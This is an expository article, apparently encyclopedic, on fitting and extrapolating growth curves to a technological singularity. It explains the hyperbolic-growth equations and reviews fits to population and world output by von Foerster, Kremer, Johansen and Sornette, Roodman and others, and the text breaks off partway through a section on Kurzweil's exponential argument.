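# Extrapolating growth curves to a technological singularity: the hyperbolic-growth argument and the static-projection critique

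## How growth curves differ, and which reach infinity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so fast that past patterns can no longer be used to predict what comes next. Some forecasters try to date it by fitting a curve to a long record of population, economic output, computing power or AI capability, then extrapolating the curve. Some curves that fit the past well reach infinity on a definite date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated such a date for world population, Friday 13 November 2026. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and Time magazine reported that year that von Foerster didn't either. Some people think the date roughly marks when the present pattern of growth must give way to another, whether a boom or a collapse. Others think it is a by-product of assuming that the old pattern will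 hold, and gives no information about the future.

### Senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" had no fixed meaning when it entered this discussion. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Half a century later, Sandberg counted nine senses of the word in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and found that many writers combine several of them without saying so.

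Four of the nine matter most for growth curves. Accelerating change means exponential or faster growth in technology, with the economy and society changing alongside it; the inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known proponent. An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which smart systems build smarter ones, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. A prediction horizon is a limit on foresight: change is so rapid, or the minds behind it so far above human ones, that nobody can work out beforehand what will follow. Sandberg links this sense to a 1993 essay by the writer Vernor Vinge. Infinite progress, finally, means that the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find this plausible. (The rest of his list consists of self-improving technology, the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a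 new form of social or biological organisation, a crisis of complexity, and the midpoint of an S-curve.)

Infinite progress is the only one of the four with a purely mathematical counterpart, the finite-time singularity. This is a property of an equation, the moment at which its growth curve reaches infinity, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "singularity" only in this sense, and doubts that anyone in the field expects the modelled quantity to become infinite. People in the field expect the model to stop matching reality some time before that moment.

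Confusing the senses of "singularity" leads to bad arguments on both sides. Sandberg complains that some critics dismiss the subject as unphysical because they assume that a technological singularity must involve an infinite quantity. But theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, and physicists treat these as signs of where a theory stops applying, not as reasons to reject it. The opposite mistake is to treat an asymptote in a fitted curve as evidence of an intelligence explosion, which is a claim about a mechanism that the curve may not describe.

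### The growth equation

Most of the curves in this literature come from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is the speed of its growth, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the returns exponent. When A doubles, dA/dt is multiplied by 2^r. With r = 0, A gains the same amount every year. With r = ½, it grows as the square of time. With r = 1, the yearly gain is proportional to A, which is exponential growth. With r above 1, the gain rises more than in proportion to A.

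Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), which is constant if r = 1 and rises with A if r is larger. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that two separate populations growing at the same exponential rate also grow at that rate when counted together, so exponential growth requires no interaction between members. If r = 2 and k = 0.1, two separate populations of size 1 gain 0.1 each per year, or 0.2 in all, whereas a single population of size 2 gains 0.4. Using an exponent above 1 therefore means assuming that members of the larger group help each other grow, for instance by copying each other's inventions.

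For r = 1, the solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. A doubles every 0.69/k years, so it eventually passes any finite level, but it never becomes infinite.

For r = 2, separate the variables to get dA/A² = k dt and integrate from the start to time t:

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and so A(t) = 1/(1/A₀ − kt)

The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t* = 1/(kA₀), when A becomes infinite. The solution can also be written as A(t) = 1/(k(t* − t)), which shows that A is inversely proportional to the time left until t*.

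Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so both curves initially grow at 10% a year. The exponential reaches 1.65 after five years, 2.46 after nine and 2.69 after 9.9. At those same times, the hyperbola reaches 2, 10 and 100. It reaches infinity at year 10, when the exponential is at 2.72.

A can rise to infinity within ten years because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A is inversely proportional to the time left, so it doubles whenever the time left halves. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 10 years, so A doubles infinitely many times before year 10. In the same example, the exponential doubles every 6.9 years.

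The same steps work for any r above 1. The result is the general hyperbolic curve

A(t) = C/(t* − t)^q, with q = 1/(r − 1)

where C is a constant and the date of infinity is t* = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)). So every exponent above 1, however slightly, produces a finite-time singularity. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case of this equation for that reason: r has to equal 1 exactly.

Sandberg recounts an argument from the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that only exponential growth, the knife-edge case of r = 1, is plausible. They applied the equation to the growth of knowledge. With r above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date in the future. With r below 1, running the curve backwards takes knowledge to zero at a finite date in the past (20 years before the start in the example above, where r = ½). Only r = 1 avoids both. Sandberg replies that a highly simplified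 model need not hold for all time, since it can describe the present and near future accurately and break down later. That seems right, but it removes the support for the hyperbola's end date as well as the objection to it, because the model is most likely to have broken down just before t*.

### Curves that level off, and curves that race without arriving

Growth in the real world usually meets a limit. The standard equation for this is the logistic:

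dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is a ceiling, such as the largest population that an environment can feed. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A nears K, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. This produces an S-curve that is steepest at the halfway point. If K is 100 in the running example, the logistic curve is at 2.65 after 9.9 years, against 2.69 for the exponential. This gap of under 2% would be hard to detect in most real data sets. The logistic curve reaches its halfway point at about year 46, when the exponential is already twice as high. Some authors on Sandberg's list use "singularity" to mean this midpoint, where acceleration turns into deceleration.

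Hyperbolic growth can also be the early part of an S-curve. Ord suggests adding a damping term that is negligible at first but dominates at large A, as the logistic equation does for exponential growth. The hyperbola would then be a good description for a short time, but possibly over a very large range of A, because A grows so quickly.

An exponential curve describes a population in which each member's contribution to growth stays constant. In a logistic curve that contribution falls as the population grows, and in a hyperbolic curve it rises. The physicists Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, derive all three curves as approximations to a single equation, in which each member's contribution is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the size of the population and K is a constant that can be positive, zero or negative.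 The population reaches infinity in finite time if K is positive, but not if K is negative. They argue that each of the simpler curves can fit a limited period but cannot be trusted over longer ones. Their own equation also needs adjusting over long periods, because K has to change sign around 1970 to fit the population record.

Between exponential and hyperbolic growth lies a narrow region that the power-law equation leaves out. Consider

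dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is superexponential. Yet the solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, an exponential inside an exponential, and it is finite at every date. It is called doubly exponential growth. Roodman finds the same behaviour in a 1988 model of human history by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology can grow ever faster without a singularity.

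Ord gives a general test for whether a growth curve reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = f(A), then A takes time dA/f(A) to grow by a small amount dA, so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. The test is whether this integral is finite. For f(A) = 0.1A², starting from 1, it is 10 years, as before. For f(A) = 0.1A, the integral grows like log A, and for f(A) = A log A, it grows like log(log A), which is extremely slow. Both grow without bound, so neither curve reaches infinity in finite time.

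If A starts at exactly 1, it does not grow under A log A, because log 1 is zero. Sandberg's version, A(1 + log A), avoids this problem. Multiplied by 0.1, it starts at 10% growth a year, like the other curves except the logistic, which starts at 9.9%.

| Year | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbola (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
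| 9 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.65 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 20 | 6.95 | 7.39 | 595 | none |
| 30 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 194 million | none |

A small change in the growth equation can determine whether a curve reaches infinity. Squaring the logarithm in the doubly exponential curve's equation gives dA/dt = 0.1A(1 + (log A)²), and this new curve reaches infinity after 15.7 years. Yet it stays below the doubly exponential curve until shortly after year 11. In year 9.9 the new curve is at 4.6 and the doubly exponential one is at 5.4, so an observer might well pick the wrong one as the more explosive. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how f(A) behaves at all higher values of A, and a stretch of data covers only some of them.

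A rising growth rate is even weaker evidence that a quantity will reach infinity. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This growth is superexponential, but the quantity never becomes infinite.

Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, took the in-between region seriously. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he argued that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, so multiplying by the number of users gives n log n. He also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and he doubted that there would be a mathematical singularity. Ord considers the n log n form plausible but easy to upset, since any tendency for ideas to get harder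 to find would push growth out of the region.

### The same curves on different axes

Much of a growth curve's persuasive force comes from how its author draws it. On linear axes, over a long enough period, exponential, doubly exponential and hyperbolic curves all look flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. A logistic curve looks the same until its growth slows, so readers can tell very little from such a graph by eye.

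On a logarithmic vertical axis, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. An exponential curve becomes a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. A logistic curve starts along that line and then flattens. Hyperbolic and doubly exponential curves both bend upwards, so the graph distinguishes exponential from superexponential growth but does not show which superexponential curves reach infinity.

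For hyperbolas, authors also make the horizontal axis logarithmic and use it to show the time left until t*. Ten years, one year and a tenth of a year left are then equally spaced. In the running example, those points are years 0, 9 and 9.9, where the hyperbola equals 1, 10 and 100. Equal horizontal steps produce equal vertical steps, so the curve is a straight line, and in general its steepness is q. The exponential rises from 1 to 2.46 over the first step but only from 2.46 to 2.69 over the next, so it bends towards the horizontal. The logistic and doubly exponential curves flatten too, because they change little in the final tenth of a year.

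*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to Roodman's paper, plots gross world product, the world's total economic output in a year, on linear, semi-logarithmic and double-logarithmic axes. The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. On linear axes, the curve is nearly flat for millennia and then rises steeply. With a logarithmic vertical axis, even the best-fitting straight line fits the data badly, so the record as a whole is not exponential. On double-logarithmic axes, with time counted back from 2047, a straight line fits closely, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. The year 2047 is infinitely far along this time axis, so extending the line implies that output passes every finite amount before that year. Roodman calls this outcome impossible but takes the fit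 as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

Anyone drawing the double-logarithmic graph has to choose t* before drawing the axis, so the date is an input to the graph, even when it comes from a separate statistical fit, as Roodman's 2047 does. Logarithmic scales also make large errors look small. Roodman's series spans a factor of about 46,000, so an estimate wrong by a factor of two would be misplaced by only about a fifteenth of the graph's height.

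Plotting the growth rate against the level of A avoids the need to choose a date. On double-logarithmic axes, the power-law equation gives a straight line with slope r − 1, which is flat for exponential growth and rises for hyperbolic growth. Roodman's model is based on this relationship between size and growth rate.

### Converting between notations

Authors use different and sometimes conflicting symbols for the same hyperbola. Von Foerster's equation, set out in lecture slides from RPI (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute), has the exponent 1 + 1/k. His k is what this text calls q, not the rate constant k above. Roodman writes the exponent as 1 + B, so B is r − 1. A classroom exercise from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) writes it as 1 + r, so its r is Roodman's B. Setting r = 1 therefore gives a hyperbola in that exercise but exponential growth in this text.

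| Source | Equation as written | Returns exponent r here | q here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster | dN/dt = α₀N^(1+1/k) | 1 + 1/k | k |
| Roodman | dy/dt = sy^(1+B) | 1 + B | 1/B |
| MAA | dP/dt = kP^(1+r) | 1 + its r | 1/its r |
| Sandberg | dX/dt = gX^φ | φ | 1/(φ − 1) |
| Ord | dA/dt = kA^r | r | 1/(r − 1) |

A large q means nearly exponential growth, because q = 1/(r − 1) is large when r is barely above 1. This is easy to get backwards, since q is the power on the time left and a larger power might suggest more explosive growth. When r = 1.01, q is 100. From the same start as before, this curve reaches 2.73 after ten years, against 2.72 for the exponential, and goes to infinity in year 1000. The date of infinity is year 100 for r = 1.1, year 10 for r = 2, and year 5 for r = 3.

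Published fits fall well inside that range. Zaccone and Trachenko give von Foerster's population curve as a constant divided by the time left, so q = 1 and r = 2. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, for gross world product since 10,000 BCE. That makes r about 1.55 and q about 1.8, so each doubling takes a little under a third of the time left, compared with half for von Foerster's curve.

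To get a date from any of these fits, a forecaster has to assume that r and k will keep their fitted values until t*. A forecast that keeps the equation and constants fitted to past data is a static projection. Exponential and logistic forecasts are also static projections when they hold the growth rate or the ceiling fixed.

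## The case for hyperbolic extrapolation

Forecasters who hold r and k fixed until t* argue that the equation describes how societies grow because it captures a feedback loop. People have ideas, and useful ideas allow the same land to feed more people or the same workers to produce more goods. A larger population then has more ideas, and each idea is worth more because it can spread to more people. Growth therefore speeds up as the world gets bigger. Advocates add that the historical record fits this pattern closely over two thousand years or more, through plagues, wars and several technological revolutions. They conclude that anyone who expects the loop to stop has to explain what will stop it.

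### A population that cooperates

Von Foerster made this argument in the journal *Science* in November 1960, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, his colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They defined an individual's productivity as fertility minus mortality, which equals the population's percentage growth rate. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers productivity, which produces logistic curves. These fit the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

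Creatures that cannot communicate have little choice but to compete, so a bigger population makes life harder for each of them. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they can form coalitions. In the limit, the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature, and each new member makes that player stronger. They saw signs of this in the growth of cities and of mass communication. So they supposed that productivity, a, rises with population, N:

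a = a₀N^(1/q)

The population gains aN people a year, where a = a₀N^(1/q) and a₀ and q are constants, so dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/q). The solution is a hyperbola, N = C/τ^q, where τ is the number of years left until t*. The population grows at a rate of q/τ and doubles in (1 − 2^(−1/q))τ years.

To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to repeat another source. A least-squares fit gave q = 0.990 ± 0.009 and an infinite population at 2026.87 ± 5.50, which is in mid-November 2026. The root-mean-square deviation, a measure of the typical gap between curve and estimates, was about 7%. For 1958, with 69 years to go, the curve gives 2.7 billion people, growing at 1.4% a year and doubling in 35 years. (The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445τ, but its own formula gives 0.50τ, so the printed figure is probably a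 slip.)

They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the margin was about ten years. If growth had been exponential, each new century of data would have pushed the fitted date later, so a stable date would be good evidence for the hyperbola. But they did not show the calculations, and the margins shrank mostly because the date was getting closer. Charlemagne's 300 years and Elizabeth's 110 are each about a quarter of the time between the ruler's death and 2026, while Napoleon's 30 years and the ten years of 1960 are each about 15% of the time remaining.

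Extended backwards, the curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago. This is not far from the 125,000 that a later data set gives for 1 million BC, even though the curve is based on only two thousand years of estimates. Further back, the curve becomes impossible, with a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his colleagues presented this as a joke about Adam, and conceded that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past.

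Friday the 13th was a joke too, since the fit's margin of five and a half years was too wide to identify a day. The satire was aimed at people who welcomed population growth because it brought them customers or voters, and who trusted technology to keep up with it. The three authors agreed with the optimists about food. The population had stayed near the curve through several technological revolutions, which suggested that people would always find a way to feed themselves. The great-great-grandchildren of people living in 1960 would therefore not starve, but Time quoted von Foerster as saying, "They will be squeezed to death."

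Von Foerster and his colleagues' serious claim was that people must choose to control accelerating population growth, because better farming will not solve the problem. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. According to Time, von Foerster regarded heavy taxes on larger families as a fairly painless way of doing this. The group wanted to change a₀ and q, and the famous date was a warning about what would follow if both stayed the same.

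### Why more people would mean faster growth

The coalition hypothesis does not explain how cooperation raises growth. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) supplied a mechanism. A plough takes as much work to invent for ten users as for ten million. Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use every invention.

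Kremer's simplest model has three parts. The first is production. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = Ap^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then Ap^(α−1), which falls as population rises.

The second is Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows when income per person is above some fixed level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income, and p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer takes α to be about two-thirds, so a 1% improvement in technology leads to about 3% more people. The historical record seems to support the assumption. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, treats it as a key fact that average living standards rose very little for thousands of years while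 technology improved and population grew greatly.

The third part is invention. If each person contributes at a rate g, technology grows by the fraction gp each year. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1−α)

Multiplying by p gives dp/dt proportional to p², which is hyperbolic growth with r = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster's fit had found. The argument applies to the world as a whole and not to single countries, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is richer than the more populous Zaire because it makes better use of inventions from everywhere.

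The obvious weak point is the assumption that inventing gets no harder as technology advances. Kremer therefore considers a more general equation, dA/dt = gp^ψA^φ, in which ψ measures the effect of population on invention and φ the effect of existing technology. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If φ is instead 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology however advanced it already is, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. The population growth rate is then proportional to p^α instead of p, which makes r about 1.67, still well above 1. As long as population depends on technology in the Malthusian way, ideas can get a good deal harder to find without ending hyperbolic growth.

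Kremer also rules out the opposite possibility, that existing technology speeds up further invention so much (φ above 1) that population hardly matters. The growth rate would then rise by larger and larger amounts. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but it did not rise by another 1.5 points in the twentieth. Combining the ancient and modern records, he roughly estimates that φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. On those figures, the past acceleration required a growing number of inventors.

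The loop can also run through output, which matters now that people in rich countries have fewer children. In a post for the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The third generation raises each input to 42 and output to 1,764. If technology grew at a fixed rate set outside the model, as in the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, this acceleration would disappear.

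The loop can produce a finite-time singularity even if no single part of it would do so alone. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) analyzes a case with a fixed population. New technology depends on existing technology raised to the power θ and on capital raised to the power β, while capital grows by investment out of output. Technology alone reaches infinity in finite time only if θ is above 1, but when capital grows alongside it, θ + β above 1 is enough. An economy in which θ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 would therefore have a finite-time singularity, even though both exponents are well below 1.

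### A million years of population

Kremer tested his prediction on estimates of world population from 1 million BC, when *Homo erectus* numbered perhaps 125,000, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion people. For each of 37 intervals, he compared the population at the start with the average growth rate that followed. If technology advanced independently of population, population size and growth rate would be unrelated. He found that each additional billion people was associated with growth 0.52 percentage points a year faster, with a standard error of 0.03, and that population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The fitted line also passed almost exactly through zero, as the simple model requires.

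Extrapolating that slope from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion gives an infinite population in about 2023, close to von Foerster's result. Kremer did not calculate a date.

World population passed a billion only in the nineteenth century, so recent decades strongly influence the slope. When Kremer gave more weight to the long early intervals, the slope hardly changed (0.50), but population then accounted for only 62% of the variation. The acceleration began long before industry. On his figures, growth averaged less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When he let the exponent vary, he got values of r between about 1.9 and 2.4, and warned readers not to rely on them too heavily.

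The ancient population figures are rough, as critics have since emphasized. Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the relationship between population size and growth. If an estimate is too low, the growth that follows it looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what his model predicts.

A single world history cannot separate the effect of population from the effects of everything else that changed with it. Kremer's second test therefore compares regions that could not share ideas. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and left the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island almost cut off from one another. If they all started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have had more advanced technology by 1500, just after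 Columbus restored contact.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but lagged behind the Old World. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the odds of five regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 120.

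The model fits the actual population densities less well. If its constant is set to match the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. That constant is also more than six times the slope Kremer found for the world as a whole. He attributes part of the mismatch to underestimates of the population in 10,000 BC, and part to treating Africa south of the Sahara as fully in contact with the rest of the Old World. Five regions are also a small sample, and they differed in climate and in native plants and animals as well as in size, so other causes could also have produced the ordering that his mechanism predicts.

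### Fits that put the date near 2050

Later authors repeated von Foerster's exercise with more data and got later dates. Johansen and Sornette used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, world output over the same period, and six share-price indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that starts in 1790. They fitted the hyperbola to the logarithms of output and share prices, which implies much more explosive growth than a plain hyperbola.

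A simple hyperbolic fit put the singularity in 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P 500. The paper treats these dates as unreliable because many different combinations of constants fitted almost equally well. To narrow the range, it adds oscillations to the curve that shorten as the singularity approaches, each about 2.8 times shorter than the last. Earlier work, some of it by the same researchers, had described similar patterns in materials about to break and in stock markets before a crash. The new curve cut the typical error of the population fit to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056. A related formula gave 2053 for the Dow Jones. The paper's final estimate of 2052 ± 10 came from refitting the population curve to eight versions of the data, with points added or removed at either end. The version that stopped in 1970 disagreed with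 the other seven.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The oscillating curve was bound to fit the population series more closely than the simpler one, because it has seven adjustable constants instead of four and the series has few points. For the Dow Jones, the researchers accepted only fits whose constants resembled those from their earlier work on crashes. The output series also depends on the population series. The economic historian DeLong (1998) built it from Kremer's population figures and from estimates of income per person that begin in 1820. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong estimated earlier incomes using a relationship between income and population growth that held from roughly 1850 to 1950. If population accelerates in such a series, output will therefore accelerate too.

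Roodman also worked with output, which he considers a better indicator than population of a society's capacity to innovate. He started in 10,000 BCE, partly because earlier numbers are even more conjectural. He also chose that date because language, which lets ideas spread far beyond their inventors' descendants, is only about 40,000 to 50,000 years old. The first figure in his series is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so his series too follows population for most of its length.

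Roodman's main innovation was to add random shocks. In a smooth-curve model, the Black Death is only a temporary deviation from the trend. He wanted a plague or a lucky invention to affect all later output, so he borrowed mathematics that economists use to price options on shares. In his model, growth still tends to rise with output, with B at about 0.55, but each step starts from wherever the last shock left the economy. The method also works with unevenly spaced data, which he needed because his first two points are five thousand years apart and his last two only nine. He hoped it would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

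Of twenty simulated histories that began in 10,000 BCE, one reached infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. Roodman (2020) reports that most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated distributions. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, the median date of infinite output is 1527. In those that start from actual output in 2019, it is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

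The shocks did not have the effect Roodman had hoped for. Starting from 2019, the fitted model puts the probability that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10^69. That figure is a poor guide to the real world because it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, and Roodman's own tests show that the model fits the last two centuries poorly. The result does show that shocks on the scale of past wars and plagues are not enough to stop a hyperbola this close to its asymptote, and that stopping it would require a change to the equation itself.

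### What to make of an impossible date

Kremer explains how the equation could change. In his full model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so as invention speeds up, population growth falls behind and income per person starts to rise. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children, so prosperity slows population growth, rather than famine or crowding. He notes in a footnote that his simple equation would otherwise produce an infinite population in finite time. Kremer therefore explains the hyperbola without extrapolating it, and he describes von Foerster's date as "presumably in jest".

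Johansen and Sornette interpret the date they extrapolate as a change of regime, as when water boils. Their example is a coin spinning on a table. It wobbles faster and faster, and in the idealised equations it would wobble infinitely fast at a definite moment, but friction takes over just before then and the coin stops. Population growth peaked around 1970, some 80 years before their date (4% of the period they studied), and they take this slowdown as a sign that the transition has begun. The new regime might be a long recession, a society that values knowledge over material growth, or a fresh acceleration after humans colonise other planets. They doubt that new technology could prevent the transition, because innovation drives the acceleration.

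This reading is hard to test because the authors count the slowdown after 1970 as support for the hyperbola, and continued acceleration would have supported it too. It also makes the forecast too vague to be much help in planning, since the "new regime" could be a recession or a boom and may have started 80 years before the predicted date.

Roodman takes the impossible date as a sign of instability. In one simulation of what might happen instead, he added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity uses up. Output shot upwards as before, then collapsed once the resources ran out. He thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, and that it will be large but finite. He also considers a plunge possible.

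### Growth from combining what already exists

The models so far assume that more people or more output leads to more ideas. Recent work tries to derive hyperbolic growth from the way ideas combine. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) start from the theory of the adjacent possible, associated with the biologist Stuart Kauffman, which holds that new things arise by combining existing ones. Three items can form 7 combinations (counting each item on its own), ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million.

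Larger combinations are presumably harder to bring off. The authors therefore let the chance of success shrink by a factor α for every item involved, where α is between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with Kremer's α. Adding up all the combinations of M items gives a total close to (1 + α)^M, which can be written as e^(βM) with β = log(1 + α). New items then appear at the rate

dM/dt = νe^(βM)

where ν sets the time scale. Call this rate ρ. Its own rate of change is β × ρ × νe^(βM), and since the last factor is ρ again,

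dρ/dt = βρ²

This is the growth equation with r = 2, so the rate of invention is hyperbolic. The derivation assumes nothing about population, and it works even when complex combinations rarely succeed. Bellina and colleagues fit it to two published lists of milestones, one running from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the other from the origin of life to the end of the Cold War. The intervals between milestones shrink roughly as the equation predicts. But both lists depend on a judgement about which events count, and recent events are easier to think of.

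The argument for world population is different. Here the items are people, and only combinations of two matter, because reproduction takes a couple. N people can form about N²/2 pairs, which makes dN/dt proportional to N² and reproduces von Foerster's curve. This explanation is unconvincing, because a woman does not have twice as many children when there are twice as many men in the world. Von Foerster had considered the advantage of having more potential mates, but thought that in most species extra competition more than cancelled it out. So the derivation from inventions does not apply to the population record, which is the main evidence for hyperbolic growth.

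Their treatment of output is closer to Kremer's. They assume that output grows in proportion to output times population, and that population is roughly proportional to the square root of output. These assumptions give r = 1.5, near Roodman's estimate of 1.55.

US patents are an exception to hyperbolic growth. Each patent combines technological codes, the patent office's categories, and the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. Because the number of codes increased at a steady pace for most of the record, patents grew exponentially over time, with no singularity. Combination leads to hyperbolic growth only when each new product quickly becomes an ingredient for the next.

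The dates from all these fits cover nearly sixty years:

| Fit | Series | r | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, year 1 to 1958 | 2.01 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population, 0 to 1998 | 1.53 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population, 0 to 1998 | 1.74 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 1.55 | 2047 ± 16 |
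| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000 to 2020 | 2 (assumed) | 2084 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Output, 700 to 2018 | 1.5 (assumed) | 2048 |

The margins are not comparable, since Roodman's is a 95% range and Johansen and Sornette's reflects the spread between versions of their data. Even so, the population dates are much further apart than von Foerster's margin of five and a half years allows. Both later teams had data from after growth began to slow. Bellina and colleagues consider it almost impossible to estimate a reliable date.

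They also argue that infinity appears only because the equations treat time as continuous. If growth happens in steps, each step adds a finite amount, and the total is finite at every date. Their continuous milestone model reaches infinity in about 2058, but the stepwise version has one milestone in 2045 and the next around 2065. Roodman agrees that delays in adopting new ideas rule out infinity, but he thinks the numbers could still become enormous. The case r = 2 supports his view. With yearly steps, a population that grew by 1,000% one year would grow by 11,000% the next and by more than a million per cent the year after.

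## The case for exponential extrapolation

An exponential curve passes every finite level but never reaches infinity, so it doesn't supply a date by itself. The forecaster has to choose a level that matters and work out when the curve will cross it. Ray Kurzweil dates the technological singularity to 2045 because he expects the computing power created that year to be a billion times greater than that of all human brains. He says growth will still be finite then, but too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow.

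Critics sometimes overlook the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of Kurzweil, traces the word "singularity" to functions that shoot off towards infinity, and treats the rate of progress as the function in his case. That description suits von Foerster's hyperbolic population curve better. A forecast like Kurzweil's can still fail if growth slows or if the chosen level turns out to be the wrong one.

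### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that technology evolves as living things do, with the products of each stage helping to create the next. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so progress speeds up. He accepts that progress with any single method of building computers follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. When it does, engineers move to another method, and the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth.

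Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each one, he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

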